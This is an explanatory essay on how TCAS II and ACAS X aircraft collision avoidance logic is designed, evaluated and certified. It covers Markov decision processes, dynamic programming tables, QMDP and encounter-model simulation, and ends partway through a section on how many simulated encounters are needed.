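# Verifying and certifying the optimised decision tables of aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X and the question of model size

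## What collision avoidance systems do, and what it means to certify one

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to manoeuvre when one of them is about to come dangerously close. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) has done this on airliners since 1990. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its instructions in a table. To produce the table, engineers described a close encounter between two aircraft as a small mathematical model, and a computer calculated in advance how good each possible instruction is in each situation the model contains. Both systems are in service. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, TCAS II version 7.1 and the ACAS Xa/Xo variant were the only collision avoidance systems that European mandates covered in April 2025. ACAS X is unusual because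 aviation authorities have approved it even though no person wrote down its individual decisions.

### The last layer

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) divide the task of keeping aircraft apart into layers in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a survey by researchers at Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, some of whom helped to design ACAS X. The first layer is strategic and is in place before takeoff. For instance, eastbound flights use odd-numbered altitudes and westbound flights use even-numbered ones. The second is tactical. Air traffic controllers instruct aircraft to turn, climb or hold, and where there is no controller, pilots look out of the window and keep clear of each other. Collision avoidance is the last layer. It acts in roughly the final minute before a potential impact, and only when the other layers have failed to keep two aircraft far enough apart.

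Collision avoidance equipment is the last safeguard, so it has to work without help from the ground, where a mistake may have caused the problem. It also has to stay silent nearly all the time, because its instructions override the controller's arrangements. Manufacturers had working devices in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines rejected them because they would have produced too many needless alarms around busy airports. TCAS followed two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. The second led Congress to make such equipment compulsory.

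Worldwide jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen nearly a hundredfold, to about one in every 650 million flight hours. TCAS accounts for only part of this decline, because radar, transponders and training improved over the same decades.

### TCAS II as a set of hand-written rules

The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. TCAS II interrogates the intruder's transponder, the same device that answers ground radar, and uses the replies to determine the intruder's distance, altitude and approximate bearing. It then applies geometric rules that have many exceptions.

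The FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) explains that TCAS alerts are based mainly on tau, the distance to the intruder divided by the closing speed, which approximates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. (ACAS X uses a related quantity under the same name.) At cruising altitudes TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which only warns the crew to look for the other aircraft, when tau falls below 48 seconds, and a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre, when it falls below 35. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they would reach these thresholds at about 12 nautical miles and a little under 9. For either advisory, a similar test on altitude must also be met.

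The logic then chooses the resolution advisory in two steps, first its direction and then its strength. To choose the direction, it extends the intruder's current path as a straight line and projects two paths for the ownship, one climbing and one descending, assuming the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g towards 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap at the closest point, but avoids sending the ownship through the intruder's altitude if the other direction gives enough room. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required gap. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet and the first step has selected "down". Four advisories remain: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500, or descend at 2,500. The logic projects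 each and selects the descent at 1,500. If the intruder also carries TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

The real logic is much longer, because engineers kept meeting encounters that the simple version handled badly. For example, an aircraft that drifts sideways towards another at a few knots can come very close while tau stays large, because the closing speed is so low. The designers therefore added a fixed distance, 0.2 to 0.35 nautical miles at low altitude, within which the horizontal test passes whatever the value of tau. But aircraft on visual approaches to parallel runways can safely fly closer together than that, so the rule causes nuisance advisories, and the FAA booklet describes these aircraft as a frequent source of them.

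### How well it works

Mid-air collisions are too rare to give useful statistics, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes this volume as a safety puck around the ownship that the intruder must not enter. NMACs are a convenient stand-in for collisions because a simulation can treat aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

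The usual measure of a system is its risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, generated 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic and simulated each with different equipment and pilot behaviour. They compared their results with earlier ones from a European traffic model.

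| Encounter, with TCAS version 7.1 | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft carry TCAS and both crews respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both carry TCAS, one crew ignores its advisory | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Intruder has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

The best-known figures for TCAS come from this study's US results for the older version 7.0, which are almost identical to those for the newer version. TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. In the European model, the corresponding factors are between 4 and 5 for one aircraft and 50 for both. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the traffic. Between 60 and 75 per cent of the aircraft in the US encounters fly level, against 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones, and TCAS has more trouble predicting the altitude of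 an aircraft that is climbing or descending. The factor of 62 therefore depends on the assumed airspace and pilot behaviour as well as on TCAS itself.

When both crews responded in the US simulations, about a fifth of the NMACs that still occurred with TCAS would not have happened without it. When one crew ignored its advisory, the share rose to more than two fifths.

The same simulations help explain the nuisance alerts. Espindle and colleagues used radar data filtered for encounters roughly like those in which TCAS would issue an advisory, and found that only about three in a thousand would have become an NMAC without collision avoidance. Most advisories will therefore look unnecessary afterwards, even when issuing them was sensible. The FAA tells operators in briefing slides that an advisory does not necessarily mean that a near collision was coming, or even that anyone had broken the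 separation rules. Crews who see many such alerts may come to distrust them, which is a problem because the system's benefit depends on crews following its advisories.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's TCAS had instructed its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The Boeing was also descending, in response to its own TCAS advisory.

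The FAA booklet stresses that the pilots manoeuvred against the displayed advisory. Katz and colleagues point to the logic, which projects a fixed future and copes badly when people depart from it. The two accounts are compatible. The most important detail for certification is that TCAS could already reverse an advisory in mid-encounter but did not do so before the collision. A reversal would have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down. FlightGlobal, reporting on the later fix, said that a reversal could fail to trigger when two aircraft chased each other vertically at nearly the same altitude. It also mentioned eight other events of this type in Europe over a recent five-year period.

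European analysts had found this weakness by modelling in early 2000, according to Espindle and colleagues. It was probably also involved in a near-collision in Japan in January 2001. The corrected logic became part of the TCAS standard in June 2008, eight years after the discovery and six after the accident. Some of that delay was due to how the system is built. Katz and colleagues write that its many interlocking if-then statements make it hard to predict how any change will affect collision risk and alert rate, so even a small change needs extensive analysis before approval. Procedures also changed. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and a controller who learns that an aircraft is following an advisory must stop giving it separation instructions.

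### Deciding when the future, and the present, are uncertain

ACAS X starts from a different description of the problem, and its vocabulary is easier to learn away from the cockpit.

Suppose a nurse walks down a narrow hospital corridor and a porter comes the other way. Each second she can walk straight on, step left or step right. The outcome depends partly on her choice and partly on chance, since the porter may step the same way. A collision is very bad, a sidestep is a slight nuisance, and stepping one way and then back is slightly worse than a single sidestep. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (how far apart the two are and which side each is on), actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or penalty at each time step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next.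 If the porter's sideways speed matters, it has to be part of the state.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A fixed plan such as "step left, then carry on" goes wrong if the porter steps the same way, but a policy also covers that case. The best policy takes into account that she will be able to react later, so it sometimes has her walk straight on for another second, because the porter may be about to choose a side and a sidestep now could turn out to be wrong. TCAS compares a few projected futures, one for each candidate instruction, and uses further rules to correct itself afterwards, whereas an MDP weighs many possible futures by their probability and includes the later decisions in each one.

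Now suppose the lights fail. The nurse hears footsteps and sees an outline, but this evidence is noisy, so she no longer knows the state for certain. The problem has become a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). She can still have a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state, such as 70 per cent that the porter is on her left and 30 per cent that he is on her right. Each new footstep changes these probabilities. A policy now has to give an action for every belief state, and there are vastly more of these than there are states, because every mixture of probabilities counts as a different one. Cockpit equipment always has some uncertainty of this kind, because transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet and the bearing of an intruder is difficult to measure from the air.

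### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. The TCAS standard contains the logic as pseudocode, so an engineer can run a manufacturer's unit and the pseudocode on the same encounters and compare the results. Verification by mathematical proof is called formal verification. No one could prove that an NMAC never happens because, as Jeannin and colleagues point out, if two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no manoeuvre can prevent one. A provable specification therefore has to state the starting positions it covers and the behaviour it assumes from both pilots.

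Validation checks whether the specified behaviour is right for the real world. In TCAS version 7.0, the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always called for a slower climb or descent. Monitoring in Europe showed that some crews responded by climbing or descending faster, which made the encounter worse even when the unit had played the announcement exactly when specified. Checking the unit against its specification would not have found this problem, because the fault lay in the specification and in how people heard the phrase. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

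Evidence for validation therefore comes from outside, from traffic models, flights and pilots' reports. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge the alerts without anyone acting on them. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible. Validation also goes out of date. TCAS II's designers planned for at most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, the densest traffic they expected over the following twenty years, and traffic kept growing.

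An authority such as the FAA, or its European counterpart EASA, certifies a system by officially accepting evidence that the equipment, its installation in a particular type of aircraft and its use by crews are safe and effective. It judges this mostly against standards that industry and regulators have agreed beforehand. Verification and validation inform that decision but do not settle it. Version 7.0 was in approved service on the day of the Überlingen collision, although analysts had known about its reversal weakness for two years.

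Writers on the subject do not always use the terms consistently. Katz and colleagues discuss formal proofs under the heading of validation, while Jeannin and colleagues call the same sort of work verification. Keeping verification, validation and certification separate still matters, because the approval of ACAS X does not show that its small, explicit model made approval possible. A model with a handful of variables might make a proof easier and yet do little to predict what a startled crew will do, and a regulator might have been persuaded by something else. The question is which of the three a small, explicit model made easier, and how.

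## From hand-written rules to an optimised table, 2009 to 2012

TCAS version 7.1 made only a few changes to version 7.0, yet it took nearly six years to develop and validate. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the people who maintained TCAS had concluded they could not go on working this way, and that the FAA's TCAS office began formal research on a successor in 2009. Much of the work took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had already spent decades on TCAS (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012).

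The laboratory's engineers proposed replacing the rules with a table computed in advance. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues tried this in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) on a simplified problem in which the system could not change an advisory after issuing it, the pilot always responded on time and the sensors were perfect. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos removed these simplifications in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011). ACAS X still has the structure they described.

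### What the engineers put into the model

The 2011 prototype makes one decision a second. Five variables describe the situation: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory on display, and tau, the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Each variable takes a limited set of values. For example, relative altitude runs from 1,000 feet below to 1,000 feet above in steps of 100 feet, and tau runs from 0 to 40 seconds. The resulting grid in the prototype's vertical table has 8.7 million points, called cutpoints.

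The possible actions are to issue no advisory, to tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or to strengthen or reverse an advisory already on display. The designers kept some of TCAS's conventions, such as the rule that a strengthened advisory cannot come first, and the computer optimises only within these limits.

When no pilot is following an advisory, each aircraft accelerates up or down at random, usually by no more than about a tenth of g. A computer cannot follow infinitely many random accelerations, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used five representative cases. In one, which has a probability of one third, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four, which each have a probability of one sixth, one aircraft accelerates up or down by a fixed amount. The resulting position usually falls between cutpoints, so the calculation divides its probability among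 the surrounding cutpoints, giving more to the nearer ones.

The prototype began with TCAS's five-second pilot delay, so the advisory variable had to include a countdown. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when real pilots depart from such a fixed pattern. The designers therefore dropped the countdown and assumed that, in each second, a pilot who has not yet responded does so with probability 1/6 for a first advisory and 1/4 for a later one. The average delays are still five and three seconds, but some pilots respond at once and about one in six takes ten seconds or more to respond to a first advisory.

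Under this geometric distribution, the chance that the pilot responds in the next second does not depend on how long the pilot has already waited, so the state only has to record whether the pilot is responding. In the simplest version, this reduces the advisory variable from 23 values to 13. With a fixed five-second delay, the optimised table contains no first advisory in the last five seconds, because no pilot could act on it in time. With the geometric distribution, some pilots may respond sooner, so a late advisory can still be worth issuing.

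Neither version includes a pilot who does the opposite of what the display shows, as the Tupolev crew did at Überlingen. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge this and suggest using radar recordings of real responses to build a better model.

The last input is a set of penalties: 1 for an NMAC, 0.01 for a first alert or a reversal, and 0.009 for a strengthening. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001. Only the proportions between these numbers matter. The penalty for an NMAC is a hundred times the penalty for a first alert, so an alert is worth issuing roughly when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. The two engineers say that they chose these numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", and later teams tuned them at length. Anyone can inspect and argue about these few numbers, whereas in TCAS the engineers' judgements about how many nuisance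 alerts a given gain in safety is worth were spread across many rules and thresholds.

### Working backwards from the collision

The method that turns this model into a table is dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works back one second at a time. Let *J*₀(*s*) be the cost of ending in state *s*, which is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected cost with *k* seconds left is then

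*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

where *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate penalty for action *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in square brackets is the cost of one particular action, and these are the values that the table stores.

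In a toy version, the ownship can only be below the intruder, level with it or above it, and the only advisory is "climb". Without an advisory, a level ownship stays level with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down with probability 0.2 each. An ownship that is above or below stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to level with probability 0.1. A climb advisory moves the ownship up one place with probability 0.8, or keeps it above if it is already there. With probability 0.2, the pilot fails to respond and the ownship stays where it is. The penalty is 1 for being level when the time runs out and 0.2 for each second of climb advisory. The advisory penalty is far higher than in the prototype, which makes its effect easy to see.

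| Seconds left | Ownship's position | Cost with no advisory | Cost of "climb" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below | 0.10 | 1.00 | No advisory |
| 1 | Level | 0.60 | 0.40 | Climb |
| 1 | Above | 0.10 | 0.20 | No advisory |
| 2 | Below | 0.13 | 0.54 | No advisory |
| 2 | Level | 0.28 | 0.36 | No advisory |
| 2 | Above | 0.13 | 0.30 | No advisory |

With one second left and the two aircraft level, giving no advisory leaves a 0.6 chance of collision. A climb advisory is better, because its 0.2 penalty plus the 0.2 chance that the pilot does not respond comes to 0.40. The calculation carries forward only the lower value for each position: 0.10 for below, 0.40 for level and 0.10 for above.

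With two seconds left and the aircraft level, silence has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.28, and a climb has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.36. Waiting is now better, even though a climb will be the right choice a second later if the aircraft are still level, because they may well have drifted apart by then and an advisory issued now would have been unnecessary.

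The gain comes from being able to decide again. If the system had to commit to a full plan two seconds before the end, its best options would be never to advise, or to advise a climb now and nothing afterwards, each with an expected total penalty of 0.40. The policy in the table reduces this to 0.28. The size of the penalties matters just as much. If the alert penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the expected total is 0.06 for an immediate climb and about 0.15 for waiting, so the system alerts at once.

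The same kind of waiting appears in the prototype's tables. If two aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same altitude and tau is still large, the best action is to issue no advisory until it becomes clearer which will end up higher. In other places, the table's advice for an ownship that is already climbing is to climb past an intruder above it, because there is too little time to turn the climb into a descent. Both results follow from the model and the penalties, not from hand-written rules, which is why Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos put much effort into plotting slices of the table so that people can check whether the advice looks sensible.

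The calculation for all 8.7 million states took less than a minute on one processor. A list of best actions would be smaller, but the file stores a value for every permitted action because the aircraft will almost always be between cutpoints. A computer can average the values at nearby cutpoints, which it could not meaningfully do with actions such as "climb" and "descend".

A model this small also makes one part of validation much faster. The backward method calculated the probability of an NMAC from every state under the finished policy in eight seconds. The two engineers estimate that simulating encounters from each of the 8.7 million states would take 17 years on the same machine, even at one minute per state. The probabilities hold only to the extent that aircraft and pilots behave as the calculation assumes, so engineers can use them to find weaknesses in the logic within a model but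 not to check the model itself.

### Folding the horizontal motion into tau

Real aircraft turn and meet at all angles, so the logic has to account for their horizontal positions. Three more variables are enough: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed, and the angle between their relative motion and the line joining them. But every added variable multiplies the size of the grid. The prototype has about 213,000 combinations of the vertical variables and about 730,000 of the horizontal ones, so a single grid for both would have more than 150 billion points, and the table would need over a terabyte.

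Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by using the fact that the system gives only vertical instructions. If climbing or descending does not affect how the aircraft move horizontally, and if the penalties along the way depend only on the advisories, then horizontal geometry matters only for determining when the aircraft will come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Their vertical separation has to be sufficient at that moment. They could therefore solve two small problems instead of an enormous one.

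The vertical problem is the one already described, solved for each possible value of tau as if the time were known exactly. The horizontal problem contains no decisions at all. For each horizontal geometry, a similar backward calculation gives the probability *D*ₖ that the aircraft will come within 500 feet in exactly *k* seconds, and the probability that they will not do so within the 40 seconds that the table covers. In flight, the system combines the two:

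*J*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *D*ₖ(horizontal state) × *J*ₖ(vertical state, *a*)

with one more term, built in the same way, for the case in which separation is not lost within the 40 seconds. The storage needed is now the sum of the two tables, 222 MB and 263 MB, where a single grid would need their product.

Seventeen seconds into one simulated encounter, the horizontal table gave a probability of about 40 per cent that the intruder would not come within 500 feet in the next 40 seconds. In the cases where it would, the average time until it did so was about 12 seconds. The expected costs were 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb. The system therefore advised the pilot to descend, although the difference in cost between a descent and no advisory was equivalent to less than 0.05 percentage points of NMAC probability. The intruder then steepened its own descent. Three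 seconds after the first advisory, the system reversed to a climb, and the two aircraft were 595 feet apart in altitude when they were closest horizontally.

The distribution of possible times is compact, and it also reduced alerts in simulation. The engineers tried replacing it with a single estimate, distance divided by closing speed, which is close to what TCAS uses. In a million simulated encounters, the single estimate produced about 940,000 alerts and one NMAC, while the full distribution produced about 540,000 alerts and two NMACs. TCAS produced about 995,000 alerts and 101 NMACs. The simulated aircraft moved in the random way that the designers had assumed when computing the table, which favours the new logic over TCAS. The large difference in alerts between the two versions of the new logic is more convincing, because both had this advantage.

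The table grew as the design matured. Jeannin and colleagues describe run 13, a version for airliners, as a pair of sub-tables. The horizontal one has 698,819 points, combining 101 distances with 187 angles and 37 speeds of relative motion. The vertical one has 38,053,125 points. They list 25 vertical rates for each aircraft, 45 relative altitudes and 33 advisory states, which multiply to 928,125 and leave a factor of exactly 41. They do not name this factor, but it is almost certainly tau, which takes 41 values in the 2011 prototype, from 0 to 40 seconds. Their count of 649 billion combined cutpoints for both sub-tables also omits the factor, as expected if the system sums over tau when it joins them. Together, the two sub-tables have fewer than 39 million points, about one for every 17,000 in the combined grid.

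There are 33 advisory states because the pilot model distinguishes a pilot who is responding to an advisory from one who is not. This gives two states for each of the 16 advisories, plus one for no advisory.

Reducing the horizontal motion to tau makes an aircraft's vertical and horizontal movements unrelated in the model, so it cannot represent an intruder that tends to level off as it turns. The calculation also stops when the aircraft first come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. This is reasonable for aircraft that pass quickly, but two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for many seconds. The engineers therefore ran the vertical calculation for five more seconds at tau equal to zero, so that the table contains advisories for this situation.

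A less obvious drawback is that each column of the vertical table treats the timing as certain. The 20-second column assumes that the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in exactly 20 seconds, then 19 a second later, and so on. Averaging over the columns amounts to assuming that the timing will become clear a second from now. This tends to make waiting look a little better than it is, because the calculation assumes the system will have better information for later decisions than it will.

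Unmanned aircraft often cannot climb or descend as fast as airliners, so their versions of ACAS X also advise turns. According to Katz and colleagues, the state of this horizontal logic consists of the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and tau. Here tau is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, because this logic does not control vertical motion. Describing the geometry takes five variables, compared with three in the vertical logic. The resulting tables are large, and researchers later tried to compress them with neural networks.

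### From the table to an advisory

The table gives costs for exact states, but in flight the system has only measurements. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modelled a sensor like that of TCAS, with typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing. At five nautical miles, an error of 10 degrees makes the intruder appear nearly a mile to one side of its real position.

The tracking software therefore produces a belief state, which is a set of possible states with a weight for each. In the prototype it contains 13 samples of the horizontal geometry, but a single best estimate of the intruder's altitude and vertical rate, which the equipment measures better. The belief state also includes the probability that the pilot is responding. Just after a first "descend" advisory, this probability is 1/6. It rises if the aircraft starts to descend as expected and falls if it does not,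 so the system needs no special rule to account for a pilot who is ignoring it.

To choose an action, ACAS X uses a method called QMDP:

π(*b*) = the action *a* with the smallest Σ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the weight of state *s* in the belief state. For each sample, the system reads the costs at the surrounding cutpoints and interpolates between them. It then takes the weighted average of the results over the samples and picks the action with the lowest average. This takes less than a millisecond.

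The toy grid shows how this differs from acting on the most likely state. Suppose one second is left and the ownship is level with the intruder with probability 0.7 and below it with probability 0.3. The most likely state is level, and the table's choice for that state is a climb. But silence has an average cost of 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45, while a climb has an average cost of 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.58. The climb is worse because it would take the ownship up into the intruder if the ownship is below. Climbing is better only when the probability of being level exceeds about 82 per cent.

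Before issuing an advisory, ACAS X also adds penalties, called online costs, to the averaged values in flight. These penalties handle some requirements that would take a lot of space in the table. Including the aircraft's height above the ground, for example, would add a variable and multiply the table's size. Katz and colleagues give two examples of what the penalties can do, which are discouraging descents near the ground and adapting the advice to a particular type of aircraft. The advisory a pilot receives therefore does not come from the optimised table alone, and a proof about the table does not automatically cover it.

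Online costs also stop two equipped aircraft from manoeuvring into each other. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other then adds a very large penalty to every advisory that would break this instruction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had tested an alternative, a table computed for both aircraft together, with each aircraft carrying out its half of the joint plan. Without messages and with realistic sensor noise, the joint plan led to twelve times as many NMACs as TCAS, because the two aircraft sometimes disagreed about which was higher. When each aircraft instead used a table that treated the other as unequipped and then obeyed the message, there were about half as many NMACs as with TCAS.

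### Several intruders at once

Each additional intruder would add at least its altitude and vertical rate to the state. With 21 values for each variable, the table would become 441 times as large. ACAS X therefore looks up each intruder separately in the same table and combines the results.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared several ways to handle more than one intruder. The simplest is to follow the advice for the nearest one, but an aircraft between two others could then descend away from one straight towards the other. Another is to add the costs across intruders, but this counts the penalty for an alert once per intruder. In one simulated encounter, the expected costs for the first intruder were 0.00595 for a descent, 0.00601 for no advisory and 0.00741 for a climb, so a descent was best. The second intruder was flying away, and its costs were 0.001, 0 and 0.001. Added together,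 the costs favour no advisory, at 0.00601 against 0.00695 for a descent, only because the alert penalty is counted twice.

The alternative is to take the larger of the two costs for each action and choose the action for which that cost is smallest. In the example this is the descent, at 0.00595, which the system advised. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses this rule. In half a million simulated encounters with two intruders and a TCAS-like sensor, the NMAC probability was 0.14 per cent with this rule, 0.17 per cent when the costs were added together, and 0.30 per cent with TCAS.

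The rule has its own weakness, because it uses costs calculated for each intruder as if all later decisions would deal with that intruder alone. It can also steer the ownship between two intruders when going round both would be safer. The two engineers called for further analysis of possible vulnerabilities.

### What QMDP gives up

The table is calculated as if the state were always known. QMDP accounts for present uncertainty by averaging costs from the table, but those costs are still calculated as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. QMDP therefore gives no value to gaining information.

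Suppose the toy system had a third option, a stronger radar pulse that shows the ownship's exact position relative to the intruder one second later, at a cost of 0.01. In the offline calculation the position is already known, so the pulse's cost is exactly 0.01 higher than that of doing nothing in every state. Averaging over the possible states preserves this difference, so QMDP would never choose the pulse, however uncertain the position was.

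Suppose two seconds remain, the ownship is level with probability 0.7 and below with probability 0.3, and no other measurement will arrive. QMDP estimates the cost of doing nothing at 0.235. The real cost is 0.325, because the ownship's position will still be uncertain when the system has to act a second later. The pulse would have a cost of 0.245, so it is the better option, but QMDP does not choose it.

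A system could avoid this by planning over belief states from the start, so that the plan accounts for what it will learn. Researchers at MIT and Lincoln Laboratory had started with this approach. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) treated collision avoidance as a POMDP, with funding mainly from the US Air Force. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues) used general-purpose solvers for such problems, so that engineers would not have to design an algorithm by hand for every combination of aircraft and sensor. Temizer continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Planning under Uncertainty for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2011).

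The FAA's programme did not take this route, largely because of the computation required. With 8.7 million states, the space of possible beliefs has millions of dimensions. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that an exact solution is usually infeasible. Approximate solvers exist, and a system can also search through possible future beliefs during flight, but it must deliver a new decision at least once a second on certified hardware.

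Slow decisions would also have held up development. The engineers judged each version by running it on a million or more simulated encounters, which took about ten minutes. If each decision had taken a second, a million encounters of 40 decisions each would have taken one processor more than a year.

They also expected to lose little by using QMDP. It tends to fail where some actions reveal much more than others, and an airliner's transponder interrogations return about the same information whether it climbs or descends. The argument is weaker for an unmanned aircraft with a forward-looking camera, because a turn changes what the camera can see. In the 2011 report, QMDP beats TCAS in simulation with realistic sensor noise, but the report does not measure the loss, because it does not compare QMDP with a planner that works over beliefs. It leaves other approximations to future work.

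Averaging at the last moment also keeps the table independent of the sensor's errors, which enter only through the belief state. If an airline fits a more accurate sensor, engineers can change the tracking software and keep the same table. They would have to recompute a policy planned over beliefs, because it would have the old sensor's errors built into it.

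## Validation by simulated encounters and flight tests, 2009 to 2018

The offline calculation simplifies how aircraft and pilots behave, and it leaves out the tracker, the online costs and the other aircraft's equipment. The engineers therefore needed evidence about the complete system in more realistic traffic. They got most of it by running ACAS X and TCAS through the same millions of simulated encounters and comparing the results. Flight tests covered far fewer encounters, and the engineers used them mainly to check the simulations.

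### Artificial encounters from real radar tracks

Recorded encounters would make the most faithful test, but very few of them come near a collision. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, explain that analysts must therefore generalise from the recordings and generate millions of new cases, using a statistical model called an encounter model. MITRE, a US research organisation, built the first in 1984 using data from 12 radar sites, and it modelled only vertical motion. Later models added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension. Real aircraft often manoeuvre several times in the last minute of an encounter, which makes a harder test because a tracker lags behind an intruder that keeps changing its motion.

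*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the main US model. The team collected tracks covering about 24 million flight hours from more than 120 radars between December 2007 and August 2008, and searched them for pairs of aircraft that had come close to each other. The model is "correlated" because at least one aircraft in each pair was in contact with air traffic control, and a controller may already have tried to separate the two. The model therefore has to generate their paths together. Separate models cover aircraft that meet without a controller's involvement, and analysts can draw those two paths independently.

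The model consists of two Bayesian networks, one describing how encounters begin and the other describing how the aircraft's motion changes from one moment to the next. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable directly affects the probabilities of another, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

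The arrows greatly reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. If an aircraft's vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration can each take ten values, they have 1,000 possible combinations. With 20 combinations of altitude and airspace type, a full list of the chances of moving from any motion combination to any other would contain 20 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 20 million numbers. If each variable depends only on its own previous value, the altitude and the airspace, three tables containing 3 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 6,000 numbers are enough. In the real models, the arrows reduced the count from hundreds of millions to thousands, few enough for the analysts to estimate from radar data. The analysts also used the data to determine which arrows to include, whereas earlier teams had relied mostly on engineering judgement.

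To produce an encounter, the computer first draws a starting situation from the first network, including the altitude layer, the aircraft's speeds, the angle at which they approach each other, and how far apart they will be at their closest. Each draw depends on earlier ones, so a high altitude makes a high speed more likely. The computer then draws repeatedly from the second network. An aircraft that is descending will probably still be descending a second later, but it may level off. Less than a minute of simulated flight produces two complete paths, which show what the aircraft would have done without collision avoidance. The simulator runs the encounter once without the system and once with it on board. When the system issues an advisory, the simulated pilot abandons the planned vertical path, usually after a delay, but keeps to the horizontal path.

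### How many encounters are enough

Running random encounters and counting failures is Monte Carlo simulation, and its precision depends on the number of failures. If the true probability of an NMAC is *p* and analysts run *n* independent encounters, the standard error of their estimate is about √(*p*/*n*) when *p* is small. Dividing by *p* gives the relative error *e*, and solving for *n* gives

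*n* ≈ 1 / (*p* *e*²)

Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative error of 10 per cent requires *n* to be 100 billion encounters. Simulating them at the 2011 prototype's speed of a million encounters in ten minutes would have taken about two years.

The encounter model avoids much of this computation because it starts when two aircraft are already close. In the US model, the probability of an NMAC with TCAS is about 0.02 per cent per encounter, and about 460,000 encounters are enough to estimate it with a 10 per cent error. Analysts can then multiply this probability by the rate of such encounters in real traffic, estimated from radar data, to get the risk per flight hour. Running both systems on the same encounters also makes the comparison between them more precise, because an unusually dangerous batch affects both.

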